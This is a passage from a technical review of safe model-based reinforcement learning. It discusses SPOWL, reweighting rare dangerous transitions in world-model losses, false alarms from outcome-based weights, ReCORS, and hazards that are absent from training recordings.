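Latyshev and colleagues' agent, SPOWL, learns a policy and a world model together, without needing a safe policy in advance. At each step, it takes the planned action only if that action's estimated return is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its estimated cost is no higher. Otherwise it follows the policy. This resembles SOOPER's fallback, but early in training SPOWL's policy is unsafe and its cost estimates are poor. When the planner counted cost only over the next three steps, its early predictions were too optimistic. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of unsafe examples.

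On the easier Goal task with the Car robot, SPOWL finished with a return of 31.3 and a cost of 1.0 per episode, compared with 34.8 and 51.2 for an agent that ignored cost. But SPOWL's cost during training averaged 0.0113 per step, or about 56,500 over five million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that early violations remain a problem. SOOPER avoids them by assuming that a safe policy is already available.

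### More weight for rare examples

Reweighting needs no new data, only some recorded examples of danger. In the earlier example of an average loss, the 0.2 per cent of transitions near a hazard supplied only 9 per cent of the loss, although their squared error was 0.5 and that of the rest 0.01. If the dangerous transitions make up half of every training batch, the loss becomes

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255,

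and they supply 98 per cent of it. Each dangerous transition now counts 250 times as much as before, and every other transition about half as much. A network with little spare capacity may then become less accurate on open floor. It may also memorise a handful of collisions without learning to predict new ones.

False alarms can increase if the weights depend on the outcome. Suppose a robot drives through a gap 1,000 times under the same conditions and clips a pillar 10 times. The true probability of a collision is 1 per cent. If each collision counts 99 times as much as a safe pass, the collisions have a total weight of 990, the same as the 990 safe passes, and the model learns a probability of 50 per cent. If the weights depend only on where the robot was, all 1,000 passes count equally and the prediction stays at 1 per cent.

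*Look Before You Leap* recommends correcting this bias with importance sampling, which reduces an example's weight in proportion to how much more often training draws it. A full correction restores the original average loss, so it also removes the extra emphasis on danger. The remaining benefit is that dangerous examples appear regularly during training, so the network is less likely to forget them.

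Several constrained agents use reweighting, mostly to predict danger rather than motion. Ju and colleagues fix the ratio of safe to unsafe examples for their robot's fall predictor to reduce missed falls. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* balances safe and unsafe states in its cost model's data. Neither method directly corrects errors in predicted motion.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) reweight the dynamics loss of a constrained agent. Their method, ReCORS, gives more weight to the quantities that appear in the safety constraint. If the only constraint is that a robot's position must stay below 0.5 metres, squared errors in position count three times as much as squared errors in a quantity that is not in the constraint. Ma and colleagues warn that this may increase the overall prediction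 error and lower the reward, but they report that it improved the level of safety they could verify. With such a simple constraint, however, the weight does not depend on how close the robot is to the boundary, so ReCORS does not correct the shortage of dangerous transitions.

Zhao and colleagues tested giving more weight to objects and contacts, which fill few pixels in an image, by adding a loss term for those regions alone. In a smaller training run on 6,400 segments, this lowered Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 3 per cent, from 7.02 to 6.84 pixels. Accuracy over the whole image, measured by PSNR, rose slightly from 24.53 to 24.58. New kinds of failure data had a much larger effect in the same study. That fits with Xu and colleagues' finding that resampling existing failures hardly helped, and with the small, mixed effect of PlayWorld's shift towards rare interactions.

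Milder weights may reduce the side effects. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) weights each class of example in the world model's loss by the inverse square root of its frequency. With two classes, one that makes up 1 per cent of the data then gets about 9 per cent of the total weight, compared with 50 per cent under full balancing. In *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018), a dynamics model trains on equal amounts of high-reward and ordinary data, but the rare events there are rewards, which do no damage when missed.

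No published study appears to give dangerous transitions a different weight when training a constrained agent's dynamics model and report the effect on both accuracy elsewhere and false alarms. Such a test would need only one set of recordings and two training runs with different transition weights.

### Hazards nobody has recorded

All three approaches miss hazards that nobody has simulated, approached or recorded. Reforge's failures come from misplaced, rotated or mistimed grasps, so a model trained on them does not learn what happens when a well-placed gripper closes on a wet bottle. SOOPER becomes cautious when its networks' predictions differ, but a glass door that the robot's sensors cannot detect does not make them differ. Reweighting cannot help with a hazard that is missing from the recordings, because there is no example to weight.

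Shmueli and Shperberg's formula for a safety margin accounts for a violation that the cost model misses, so it correctly does not certify a limit of zero in their two-action example. But an engineer who estimates the model's cost error from recordings that don't include the violation will get zero and set the margin too small.
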